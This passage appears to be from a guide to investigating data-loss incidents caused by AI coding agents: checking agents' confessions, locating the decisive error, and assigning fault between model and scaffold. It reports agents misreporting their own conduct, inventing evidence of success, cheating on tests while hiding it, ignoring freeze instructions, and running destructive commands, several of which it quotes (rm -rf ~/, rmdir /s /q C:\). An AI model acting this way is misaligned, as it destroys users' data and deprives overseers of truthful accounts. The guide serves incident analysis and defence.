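All of these tests concern short answers, not a long session in which the agent has just done serious damage. Studies of agents' reports on their own conduct are closer to this case, and their results are worse. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested four open-weight models on tasks where they sometimes broke a rule after reading the fact that made the action improper. After these violations, 5% of Gemma-4's reports were false, compared with 7% for gpt-oss, 46% for Qwen3.8 and 71% for Muse. Showing the model the true activity log before it reported reduced one kind of false account only from 80% to 71%. An investigator therefore still needs to read the logs, even after showing them to the agent and asking it to try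 again.

Asking an agent how it generally behaves is not much use either. In 96.4% of answers, the 14 models in *AgentHabit* (2026) picked "explicit admission" as their typical way of handling their own mistakes, but they explicitly admitted them in only 22.9% of observed cases.

Training may make models' accounts of their own actions more reliable. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early proof of concept for training models to report when they break instructions or take shortcuts. An investigator should not assume that a deployed agent has had such training unless its developer has documented it.

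### Reasoning written before the action

Many models produce reasoning text before they call a tool. This text deserves more weight than a confession written after the failure, because it was already in the conversation when the model chose the command and could have influenced that choice.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* covers 467 episodes in which agents cheated on a test instead of following the specification. In 97% of them, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, but only 55% of the reports to the user disclosed it even partly. Someone who read only the reports would have concluded that many of these agents had not noticed the conflict.

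Earlier reasoning is still the model's own account of what it is doing. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent filling in a field for its reasons may write a coherent story that does not reflect how it decided, and proposes checking such fields against independent records. *The Agent Knew* reports that the open models tended to invent a justification after the violation, while frontier models on a separate benchmark invented the authorisation before it. If the reasoning includes a claim that the user approved a deletion, the investigator should look for a record of that approval.

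Session records often contain little of the model's reasoning. Of the 5,851 real coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, only 11.5% contained any, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that only a summary was kept. Some developers, including those of GPT-5.6 and Gemini, supply only a summary of the reasoning. If a summary contains no warning, that is weak evidence that the model never wrote one.

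### Testing a confession

An agent's confession usually mixes statements about events with statements about motives, and the two need to be handled separately. In the method below, each statement is treated as a hypothesis.

1. Save the confession with the exact question that prompted it and everything else in the conversation at that moment.
2. Split it into claims small enough to be true or false on their own. "I ignored your freeze and wiped the database" contains at least three: that a freeze was in force, that the model had it in its input, and that the agent's command removed the data.
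3. For each claim, name the record that would settle it, and use one that the agent could not have written or edited.
4. Check that the record concerns the same system, version and time as the claim.
5. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unsettled.

The fourth step is easy to skip. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported its fix as "deployed and healthy". The records did contain a healthy result, but it came from an older version of the software, and the new version had not yet started. In a deletion case, the equivalent mistake would be to accept a log entry for the right command on the wrong database.

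The laboratory incident shows the method at work, since Cuadros and Maiga published both the agent's statements and the records behind their own account.

| Agent's claim | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The installation failed because a program was missing | Shell log and folder listing | Contradicted: 107 components installed successfully, and only later steps failed |
| An order not to install the tool was in force | Messages between the two agents, including an acknowledgement | Supported |
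| It kept going when it met technical obstacles | Shell log, ending in a blocked administrator command | Supported |
| It took the word "continué" ("continue") as approval | Conversation log: it announced the approval and ran the first command in the same turn | The sequence is supported, but the motive is unsettled |
| A forwarded article made the benefits seem to outweigh the order | None, and the agent had recommended the same tool six hours earlier | Unsettled |

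The agent in this case had unrestricted access to the machine's command line, so a careful investigator would also check whether it could have edited the shell log. Nothing in the published account suggests that it did.

Claims about causes are the most likely to stay unsettled. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents had admitted or corrected after a user challenged them. They could not settle 56 of these (about one in seven) from the records, even though the agent had already conceded the point. In 25 of the other 339, the agent presented a cause that the evidence did not isolate. One agent stated as fact that a particular audio component produced no sound, when the fault could have been elsewhere in the same chain. An agent that names the command responsible for a deletion may be guessing in the same way.

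An agent's account of a failure can pass every check and still be badly incomplete. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. The reports also matched an agent's stated plan more closely when its actions departed further from that plan. After checking the account, the investigator should therefore review the tool calls it leaves out, starting with any that could have changed data.

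### What a confession can still contribute

A confession can help to show that a rule was in the model's input, because models reproduce text from the conversation far more reliably than they explain themselves. But a word-for-word quotation, like the Replit agent's from `replit.md`, shows only that the rule was there by the time the agent confessed. To show that it was there when the model chose the command, the investigator has to rule out that it was added later. The trajectory should show whether the agent reopened the file after the deletion, the user pasted the rule into a question, or the scaffold added it again after compaction. If none of these happened, the scaffold probably had not lost the rule, and the error more likely came from the model. An agent's failure to mention a rule is much weaker evidence that the rule was missing, since agents' reports omit so much.

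Confessions are also useful as leads. One may name a command, a file or a credential that nobody had thought to look for, and checking takes little effort even if the agent was wrong. Investigators can also test the reasons an agent gives. For example, if it says it mistook the live database for a test copy, they can replay the task with a clearer database name and see whether the model acts differently.

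A false confession is a separate finding from the cause of the loss. If the agent misreported accurate information in its input, that is a second model fault. The confession may also have caused further harm, for instance by persuading a user not to try a backup that would have worked.

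## Finding the step at which the run went wrong

Once the trajectory is secured, the investigator can look for the step that led to the loss. It is usually quicker to work backwards from the harm, asking at each step whether the damage depended on it, than to read from the start, because long runs contain many mistakes that don't affect the outcome. For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, more than seven per run, but only one in each run was responsible for the failure. The agents later repaired 62% of the others.

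### Three points to mark

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) marked three points in each failed run they studied. The decisive error is the step (one piece of reasoning and one action) that determined the eventual failure. Lock-in is the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign is the earliest output showing that something had gone wrong.

In the paper's main example, GPT-5 ran in a scaffold called Terminus2 and had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose history the program git tracks. The first visible sign of trouble came at step 23, when the agent ran `git add -A` to record its new files and got an error that the folder was not a repository.

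Reading backwards, the investigator would ask when the agent got into the wrong folder. In steps 7 to 22 it wrote web pages into `/app` without any error. Those steps inherited the wrong location and did not cause it. At step 6 the agent tried to create a branch and began building the site. Zhao and colleagues put lock-in here, because the agent never questioned its location again. The decisive error came at step 2, when the agent ran this command:

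`REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"`

The command was meant to find the repository and move into it. It printed nothing, and the agent assumed it had worked, but the agent was still in `/app`. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a `cd` that silently failed. The search probably found nothing. When that happens, `dirname` returns a dot, meaning the current folder, and `cd` succeeds without changing folders. Running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, would have exposed the mistake.

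Lock-in means only that nobody saw a recovery. This agent could still have recovered by copying its pages into the repository at step 15, or even after step 23. For a deletion, lock-in depends on backups. Without any, it happens when the database executes the command. In the Replit case, if the database was already empty when the agent looked, the decisive error came before the famous push.

### Choosing the decisive error

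In Qi and colleagues' counterfactual test, a step is decisive if replacing it with a correct one, with everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. The earliest decisive step is the origin. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for inherited errors. If an instruction already contains the mistake and the agent receiving it merely carries it out, the instruction is the origin.

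The step that determined the outcome may not have been a mistake. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, count a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time. In the invented case where an administrator had stored the production login under the name "test", the reset command determined the outcome, but the model had no reason to avoid it. The investigator should record separately which step determined the outcome and whether that step was a mistake.

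Investigators also need a different definition of failure from the one used in most studies. Benchmarks count a run as failed if the agent does not complete its task. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build worked, so the benchmark scored the run as solved, but for an investigator the failure is the lost experiment. Across 2,518 runs, Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. A keyword search missed 77% of them, so searching a trajectory for familiar deletion commands cannot replace reading it.

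Sometimes there is no single step to find. In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the failure built up gradually. An investigator who finds several weak decisions and no turning point should list them all.

### When and why coding agents fail

Zhao and colleagues studied seven models in three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks with automatic tests. They annotated 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final labels.

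The median failed run lasted 27 steps, with the decisive error at step 7. Half the runs were unrecoverable by about step 12, and the first visible sign, where there was one, typically came around step 16. An investigator who reads only the few steps before the error message will often miss the cause. The median run became unrecoverable one step after the decisive error, and 39% of runs became unrecoverable at the same step as the error. But 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps after it.

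The study sorts decisive errors by what triggered them:

| Category | Trigger | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | Acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| | Neglecting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading a command's output | 4.4% |
| | Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Lacking knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
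| | Choosing a sound plan but executing it badly | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Meeting an external obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

An error is epistemic if the agent already had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. In one run, the agent saw the message `sudo: not found`, which means only that `sudo`, a program for running commands as an administrator, is missing. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder `/srv/shared`, so it created the folder under `/root` instead. Since `/root` is the administrator's home folder, the agent probably had the necessary rights already. Investigators therefore need to check an agent's beliefs about its own permissions too.

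Epistemic errors were the largest category in all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, accounting for 44% to 80% of failures. Between 19% and 45% of runs succeeded, depending on the combination.

Most agents kept working after lock-in. Only 18% of failed runs ended quickly, and agents spent 39% of all steps after lock-in trying to fix the wrong problem. In 26% of failed runs, the agent used invented evidence to claim success. The invention began at or after lock-in in 84% of those cases, so Zhao and colleagues regard it as a consequence of failure rather than a cause. An investigator who finds a made-up test result should therefore look for the decisive error in an earlier step.

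Successful and failed runs differed in whether the agent responded to errors in time. Agents reacted to at least one error signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Errors alone do not distinguish the two groups, since 71% of successful runs also contained at least one.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could catch failures as they happened. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of 600 runs and asked whether each run had already locked in. 82% of its alarms were correct, but it caught at most 28.8% of locked-in runs and flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in. These results are a reason to be cautious about concluding that a user watching the session should have noticed the failure.

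The models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may fail at different points. Some evidence suggests that recovery is still difficult. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, on building software in stages. When a stage failed and the agent received a report of what was wrong, it got everything working within two corrections only 15.4% of the time.

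### Runs the study left out

The 9.4% figure for environment causes probably underestimates how often something other than the model is at fault. Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs, but 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of infrastructure and scaffold conditions. They excluded these runs because nobody can annotate an incomplete trajectory.

They then kept only 89 of the 240 tasks, those with a nearly complete set of runs, which would tend to remove the tasks where scaffolds and infrastructure broke most. Even those 89 tasks were missing 75 runs. If all 75 had failed for environment or scaffold reasons, including them would raise that share from 9.4% to about 15%.

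The exclusion is reasonable in a study of how agents behave, and Zhang and colleagues made a similar one. But because of it, an investigator cannot use these percentages as the odds that the model was at fault in a new incident. *Pairing Matters* (2026) kept such cases when it sorted 1,100 unsuccessful coding runs. One of its five failure types covers breakdowns between model and scaffold, such as a sandbox failure or a finished fix that the scaffold loses.

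### Asking another model to find the step

Reading a run of a hundred steps or more is slow, so researchers have asked another model to read the log and name the decisive step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced this task, called automated failure attribution, and a benchmark, Who&When, of 184 failed runs, mostly by groups of cooperating agents. The paper tested showing a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking which half contained the mistake. According to *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), the models found fewer than 15% of the decisive steps.

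Later models do better on the same benchmark. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the step where the run went wrong in 52.4% of the shorter logs, and Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the longer ones. The second figure is uncertain because the percentages suggest a test set of only 28 long logs.

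*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) has the best result on coding agents. Its tool hides most of the output in a trajectory and lets a model open the parts it needs.

| Source | Type of run | Average length | Best exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, shorter logs | 9 steps | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, longer logs | 29 steps | 39.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Software repair | 28 steps | 26.8% |
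| Rahman and colleagues | Terminal tasks | 33 steps | 32.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Software repair and new features | 52 steps | 55.9% |
| Qi and colleagues | Software repair and new features | 120 steps | 24.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Coding, travel planning and web tasks | 156 steps | 24.1% |

Wang and colleagues measured the 55.9% accuracy under favourable conditions. They started with 500 runs and kept 102, each with exactly one failing test, and they gave the tool that test's error message. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy was 52.0%, but it fell to 34.3% when they removed the step that makes a first diagnosis from the test failure. An accidental deletion rarely comes with a failing test, so 34.3% may be closer to what an investigator can expect.

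In 81% of its misses, the tool named a step that was too late, by an average of 14.5 steps. It did worst when the error came in the first fifth of the run, because there was little earlier correct behaviour to compare the error with. A model's answer can still be a useful place to start reading. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 named the exact step in only 21.9% of software repair runs but came within three steps in 48.7%. The investigator should read backwards from the named step.

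Some benchmarks produce far higher scores, but these should be discounted. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run (*ReCast*, 2026). *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the wording of a step can reveal an inserted error. In two of Who&When Pro's agent systems, a simple word-based classifier identified the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from each step's reasoning in isolation. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of the errors that agents had made on their own, which are more like the errors in real incidents.

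People also disagree about where a run went wrong. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators marked the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Zhao and colleagues report much closer agreement, but their annotators worked from a draft by the same model, which may have made their answers more similar. Two investigators should therefore mark the run independently, before either sees a model's suggestion.

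### The same step can have different causes

Finding the decisive step does not show which part of the system caused it. In the `cd` example, the model assumed without checking that it had moved, but the scaffold may also be at fault. Git normally prints an error when someone runs the step 6 commands outside a repository, and the published excerpt shows no output there. The excerpt may be abridged. But if git did print an error and Terminus2 failed to return it, the model missed a warning 17 steps before the first visible sign of the problem.

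A different scaffold could cause the same mistake in another way. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) lists a shell call that loses its working directory as a sign of a scaffold fault. With that fault, `cd` would work but the next command would start back in `/app`, and the decisive step would still be step 2.

Wang and colleagues replaced the marked step with a better one in 30 runs and let the agent continue. All 30 runs then succeeded, but they point out that this does not prove the step was the only cause. The test also cannot show whether the model or the scaffold caused the bad step, because a handwritten replacement bypasses whatever produced it. In the invented case of the lost freeze, replacing the command to drop the table with a question to the user would save the data whether the model had ignored the freeze or the scaffold had deleted it from the conversation.

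The labelling rules can also bias the result towards blaming the model. Rahman and colleagues judge only the agent's reasoning and actions, so a false result from the scaffold can never count as the mistake. Zhao and colleagues have no category for scaffold faults within a completed run, so they could count a requirement lost in compaction as an epistemic error. Jarmak reviewed a wide range of research and engineering records and concludes that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system.

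The diagnosis tool in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) first identifies the steps responsible for a failure, then links them to particular layers of the scaffold to find the cause. It compares diagnoses from several runs before changing anything, since a single failure may be accidental.

Permission problems are even harder to find this way. People usually set permissions before the run begins, so an overly broad login never appears as a step unless the agent picks up the credential during the run. Attribution will always lead to one of the agent's actions, even if a read-only login would have made that action harmless.

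## Telling a model error from a scaffold fault

An investigator can ask four questions about the decisive step and answer them from the records, without relying on the agent's explanation. Did the model's input still contain the relevant instruction? Were the tool results accurate? Did the scaffold run the command that the model issued? If the product was supposed to have a confirmation gate, did one exist and did it trigger?

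The investigator should first confirm that the agent caused the damage. In March 2026, a user reported that Claude Code was wiping uncommitted changes from a git project every ten minutes. *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) called the evidence thorough. It included more than 95 log entries at exact ten-minute intervals, and monitoring that showed only the Claude Code program touching the project. The user later traced the resets to a tool they had built, which was running on the same machine. Closing Claude Code and waiting ten minutes would probably have exposed the mistake.

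### Was the instruction still in the input?

The record to read is the exact input that the scaffold sent at the decisive step, not the conversation on the user's screen.

The rule may appear in a summary in different words, so a search for its exact wording can miss it. For example, "Do not touch the customer database until Monday" might become "the user is being careful with customer data", which still mentions the subject but no longer forbids anything. The investigator should copy out both wordings and note how much text separates the summary's version from the command.

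If the model was never told about a rule, such as a freeze, and its command was reasonable for someone who didn't know the rule, the scaffold is at fault. The model is still at fault if the command was reckless even without the rule, for example deleting the only copy of live data to get past an error message.

The investigator should also check which model received the input, because a scaffold can switch models during a session. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Anthropic's safety system had moved the session to an older model, Opus 4.8, before the command that deleted the directory. According to the headline, the switch "may have contributed". To show that it did, an investigator would have to test whether the original model avoids the mistake.

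### Did the tool results tell the truth?

The investigator compares the result in the trajectory with a record from the system that ran the command. One detail to check is the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, normally zero if it succeeded. If a command fails and the scaffold passes on neither the exit code nor the error message, the model may reasonably continue.

In a Hacker News thread copied by frontpage, one programmer recalls coding tools that did not tell the model whether a command had failed, cut the command's output until it was useless, or left out the contents of a file that the user had told the tool to send. These are one person's recollections, but an investigator can look for each of these faults.

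An investigator needs to know which shell the scaffold used before interpreting an empty result. In the older Windows command prompt, `mkdir`, which creates a folder, prints nothing when it succeeds. In PowerShell, the newer Windows shell, it prints the new folder's details, so an empty result there is suspicious.

The scaffold can also accurately pass on something misleading, such as a production login that somebody has misnamed "test". The fault is then in the access the agent was given, not in the scaffold.

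### Did the scaffold run the command that the model issued?

A command can change meaning between the model and the operating system. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a user of Cursor, another coding agent, describes asking it to move a folder to another drive, with commands set to run automatically. The agent moved the folder, then decided to delete the empty original. A quoting error turned the command into `rmdir /s /q C:\`, which deletes everything it can on the main drive, and about 200 GB was deleted.

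A reply in another Cursor forum thread, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, calls the scenario familiar. When PowerShell hands a quoted path to the older command prompt, the path can collapse to the top of the drive. A third report, *[Windows] Agent Shell*, prints the command that ran:

`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\""`

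The agent was trying to delete one temporary folder. The reporter blames a backslash before a closing quotation mark and the fact that the shell was working inside the folder it was deleting. The reporter argues that the platform is at fault, not the prompt.

The printed command alone can't show whether that is right. If the model wrote the whole line, it issued a badly quoted command and the scaffold ran it as written. If the model wrote a plain `rmdir` and the scaffold added the `cmd /c` wrapper and the backslashes, the scaffold turned a safe command into a destructive one. To tell which happened, the investigator needs both the model's tool call and the text the operating system received.

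Sometimes the model itself writes a plainly destructive command. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis of a Claude Code session that deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, where `~/` is the user's entire home folder. Claude based the analysis on the user's log, so anyone with the log can check it. If the log is accurate, the shell ran the command as written.

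Variables make the comparison harder because the same text can refer to different folders at different times. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the model was trying to change `$HOME`, which holds the location of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake. These sessions typically had full access, with no sandbox (a restricted area that limits what commands can reach) and no automatic review.

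Sottiaux calls this an honest mistake by the model but does not say how the mix-up happened. The scaffold could have contributed. Suppose the model changes `$HOME` in one tool call and deletes `$HOME` in the next. If the scaffold starts a fresh shell for every call, the change is lost and the second call deletes the real home folder. The model would be at fault if the scaffold's instructions had stated that each call starts a fresh shell. If they had omitted this or implied the opposite, both the model and the scaffold would have contributed.

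### Did a promised gate exist, and did it fire?

The investigator should establish what the product was supposed to do, using the documentation for the installed version and the settings in force on the day of the failure. The scaffold's log should then show whether the gate ran and with what result.

Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the command from running, from an effective gate, which blocks the commands it rejects. A log entry reading "rejected" followed by a successful deletion suggests that the review was only advisory.

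An approval gate can also fail to appear. One commenter in the Hacker News thread asked Claude Code to try a different approach to a database change, and Claude Code deleted the whole database. The commenter says it had been asking for approval until then and that automatic acceptance was off. If the settings log confirms this, the scaffold failed to stop a bad command the model proposed, so both were at fault. If the log shows that an earlier click had approved all similar commands, the gate may have worked as designed.

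When a person approves the command, the investigator has to find out what that person could see. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code to remove one stale worktree (an extra working copy of a git project). The agent suggested a wider cleanup, he approved it without much scrutiny, and within thirty seconds all 29 of his active worktrees were gone, along with their uncommitted changes. The agent had used `--force`, which makes git delete worktrees even if they contain unsaved work. He had a fair chance to refuse if the approval request showed that option and the full list of folders, but almost none if it showed only "clean up worktrees".

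### The decision table

| What the records show | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The input was complete and accurate, the harmful command ran as issued, and no promised gate failed | Model |
| The scaffold lost the rule, and the command was reasonable without it | Scaffold |
| The scaffold lost the rule, but the command was reckless anyway | Both |
| The rule was in the input, but the scaffold had weakened or buried it | Both |
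| The scaffold returned a false or incomplete result, and the model had no other warning | Scaffold |
| The scaffold returned a false or incomplete result, but the model overlooked another warning | Both |
| The scaffold changed a safe command into a harmful one | Scaffold |
| The model issued a harmful command, and a promised gate did not stop it | Both |
| A person approved a harmful command that the gate had shown clearly | Model, with the approval recorded separately |
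| A record is missing that could change the outcome | Undetermined |

If two rows apply and point to different parts, the outcome is "both". The investigator should use "undetermined" only when a missing record could change the outcome. For example, if the log shows that the scaffold rewrote a harmless command into `rmdir /s /q C:\`, a missing compaction summary makes little difference. When the outcome is "undetermined", the investigator should name the missing record so that someone can ask for it.

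The table covers only the model and the scaffold. A "model" outcome does not mean that the agent's access was reasonable.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. He is a product lead at the security firm Cyware and describes himself as "a curious product manager", not a developer, according to a Mashable report quoted by Slashdot. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files to a folder called `anuraag_xyz project`.

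The agent found that it could not rename the folder it was in. It then issued `mkdir` to create the new folder next to the old one, and ran this command:

`move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

The two dots mean the folder one level up. `move *` moves only files, so the original folder still held its subfolders afterwards, and the agent moved them one at a time. When Gupta looked for the new folder on his desktop, it wasn't there.

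After the files had vanished, the agent wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the agent itself had misread the later moves as successful. The word "likely" shows that this was a guess. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* nonetheless describes a failed `mkdir`, followed by moves that overwrote all but one file.

The overwriting theory comes from Gupta's analysis, which he wrote with an AI's help after admitting that he knew almost nothing about how these Windows commands work. He argued that `move` treated the missing folder's name as a new file name, so each file replaced the one before. Several Hacker News commenters disputed this. One wrote that moving several files to a missing folder makes `move` stop with an error, and another that it creates the folder. Either behaviour would rule out the overwriting. A third pointed out that overwriting would have left one file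 with the folder's name, and that the session's output listed no such file.

Part of the disagreement may come from the two Windows shells, since `move` is a different command in each. Anyone can test this by running the same line on a few disposable files in both shells. Until someone does, even how the files disappeared is uncertain.

For the question of fault, the most important record is what the scaffold returned to the model after `mkdir`. The database entry links to what it calls a purported record of the full PowerShell conversation. An investigator should look there for the output, the error text and the exit code, and compare them with these possibilities:

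- If the result contained an error and the model carried on, the model was at fault.
- If `mkdir` failed but the scaffold reported success, the scaffold was at fault. Programmers normally rely on an exit code of zero, and the model could reasonably do the same.
- If the result was blank and gave no exit code, both contributed. The scaffold withheld the outcome, and the model moved a user's files without finding it out.
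- If `mkdir` worked, the agent's explanation is wrong and the files may have gone somewhere nobody looked.

The folder's name contains a space, so the quotation marks also had to reach the shell intact. There is no evidence that they didn't, but misplaced quotation marks caused damage in the Cursor reports, so it is worth comparing the issued command with the one that ran.

Listing the parent folder right after `mkdir` would have shown whether the new folder existed. After the first move, the agent looked at the original folder and found the subfolders still there. Listing the destination then would have saved at least the subfolders. The agent could also have joined the commands so that the move ran only if `mkdir` succeeded, or ended the destination path with a backslash. According to one commenter's test, a trailing backslash makes `move` refuse a missing folder.

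However, the scaffold may have made checking harder. The agent repeatedly said that it could see only the project folder, yet its shell commands apparently targeted the parent folder. If the scaffold let the model send files to a folder the model couldn't see, the scaffold was also at fault. That would help explain why the agent couldn't find the files afterwards.

It is unclear from the public accounts whether the model or the scaffold was at fault. The model probably made at least one mistake, because it twice moved files without checking the destination. But depending on the `mkdir` result, the scaffold could still be to blame for much or all of the failure.

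### The deletion of 48,000 files

The second case is easier to classify, although the evidence for it is weaker. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported on 25 September 2026 that Claude Code had allegedly deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. The source was a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Other outlets repeat the same post, so they add no independent evidence. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

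The developer was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the instructions were to copy the necessary files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last job was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the mirror.

According to Antipov, the agent then found that an existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote a new script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. These junctions led to the live project.

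Suppose `mirror\prices` is a junction to `live\prices`. A safe cleanup would remove the junction and leave its target alone. A script that treats the junction as an ordinary folder opens it, finds `mirror\prices\2019.csv` and deletes that file, which is actually the only copy of `live\prices\2019.csv`. According to the developer's analysis, the script did this across the project and left the junctions in place.

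The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions. The developer attributed 7,332 of them to the old mirror, so the other 48,218 were live files. The script also deleted files in the project's `.git` folder. InternetUA reports that git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer admitted there was no up-to-date copy on another server.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says that the AI treated the junctions as actual folders and followed them. The script actually followed them, after the model had finished writing it. This affects where an investigator looks, because the model never considered whether to open a junction during those 103 seconds. The decisive error likely came earlier, when the model wrote a deletion script that did not handle junctions safely or ran it without a trial.

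| Check | What the public accounts show | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the input | The developer reportedly told the agent to leave the originals alone. Nobody has shown whether compaction removed this during the eleven jobs | The model's input when it wrote the script |
| Truthful tool results | Unknown | Any earlier folder listing, and whether it marked the junctions |
| Command as issued | Apparently yes, since the agent's own script did the deleting | The script as the model wrote it, compared with the file on disk |
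| Promised gate | Unknown. Claude Code's built-in sandbox did not support Windows without WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows | The approval mode and the text of any request |

The first check matters less here than usual. The agent seems to have been trying to delete only the mirror, so a reminder to protect the originals might not have changed the script. The relevant fact was that the mirror contained links. The `dir` command in the older Windows shell labels each of these links `<JUNCTION>`. If that label appeared anywhere in the model's input, the model overlooked a direct warning. If the scaffold's listing tool showed junctions as plain folders, the scaffold is partly at fault.

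Even without that warning, the model could have tried a dry run, in which the script lists the files it would delete without deleting them. The list would have contained about 55,550 files, far more than the 7,300 or so that the copy held of its own. The names would not have revealed much, because every path would have started with `mirror`.

The provisional outcome is therefore a model error, but it would change to "both" if the folder listing was misleading. An approval gate might not have helped much, because a request to run a cleanup script on a test copy sounds harmless. The script went through roughly 470 live files a second, too fast for anyone watching to stop it in time.

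### When the scaffold buries a rule

The hardest cases are those where the rule was in the model's input but the scaffold made it hard to notice. Suppose a user writes "the customer table is frozen" at the start of a session, and six hours later the model drops the table. The user's sentence was still in the input, but several hundred pages of test output came after it.

The tool maker could say that the model received the rule and a better model would have followed it. The model developer could reply that the same model would have followed the rule if the scaffold had repeated it next to the database tool. Both can be right, since either change would have prevented the loss.

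The investigator can still judge how much the model and the scaffold each contributed. The model has little excuse for breaking a rule that the scaffold repeats before every database command, but much more if the rule appeared only as a vague half-sentence in the middle of a summary. Its responsibility also depends on how serious the command is. A model can reasonably rely on its general impression of the instructions when formatting a file, but it should look for restrictions before dropping a table, because the search takes seconds and the mistake may be permanent.

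Users can bury a rule themselves by adding many others. One Hacker News commenter used to have Claude add a rule to its standing instructions after each mistake, and found that its behaviour became less predictable as the rules accumulated. This is only one person's impression, but it is a reason to read the whole instruction file, not just the rule the agent broke, because two rules may conflict or a later one may seem to replace an earlier one.

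Evidence about the model's general behaviour can help if it comes from the right scaffold. Developers often publish safety test results for a new model in a system card. Results on destructive or out-of-scope actions directly measure how likely the model was to be at fault only if the test resembled the incident. Given the spread that Qu and colleagues found between scaffolds, a developer that tested Sonnet 4.6 only in the most cautious scaffold could publish a figure about 25 times lower than one from the least cautious.

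The investigator should therefore ask the developer whether the test used the same scaffold version and approval mode that customers receive. They should also ask whether the sessions were long enough to trigger compaction, and whether the score counts attempted deletions or only successful ones, since a gate can reduce successful deletions without changing the model's choices. Sottiaux's statement about GPT-5.6 does concern the shipped product, but "a handful of reports" is not a rate, because it doesn't include the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

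### A freeze stated only in words

Replit's freeze was a written instruction in a project file, with nothing in the software to enforce it. There is a good case for calling that arrangement a design fault. Such a freeze leaves the agent's permissions unchanged, so it depends on the model making the right choice every time, and even a very reliable model will eventually fail. Suppose it respects the freeze in 99.9% of the steps where it could break it, and each step is independent. Over 1,000 such steps, the chance of at least one violation is:

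1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

This is only an illustration, since real steps are not independent, but it shows why a per-step failure rate that looks tiny can be unacceptable for a production database. A database freeze is also simple to enforce, whereas the model's judgement is hard to guarantee. The fault is worse if the product lets users believe a stated freeze is binding. An agent that replies "understood, no changes will be made" gives the user no reason to look for stronger controls.

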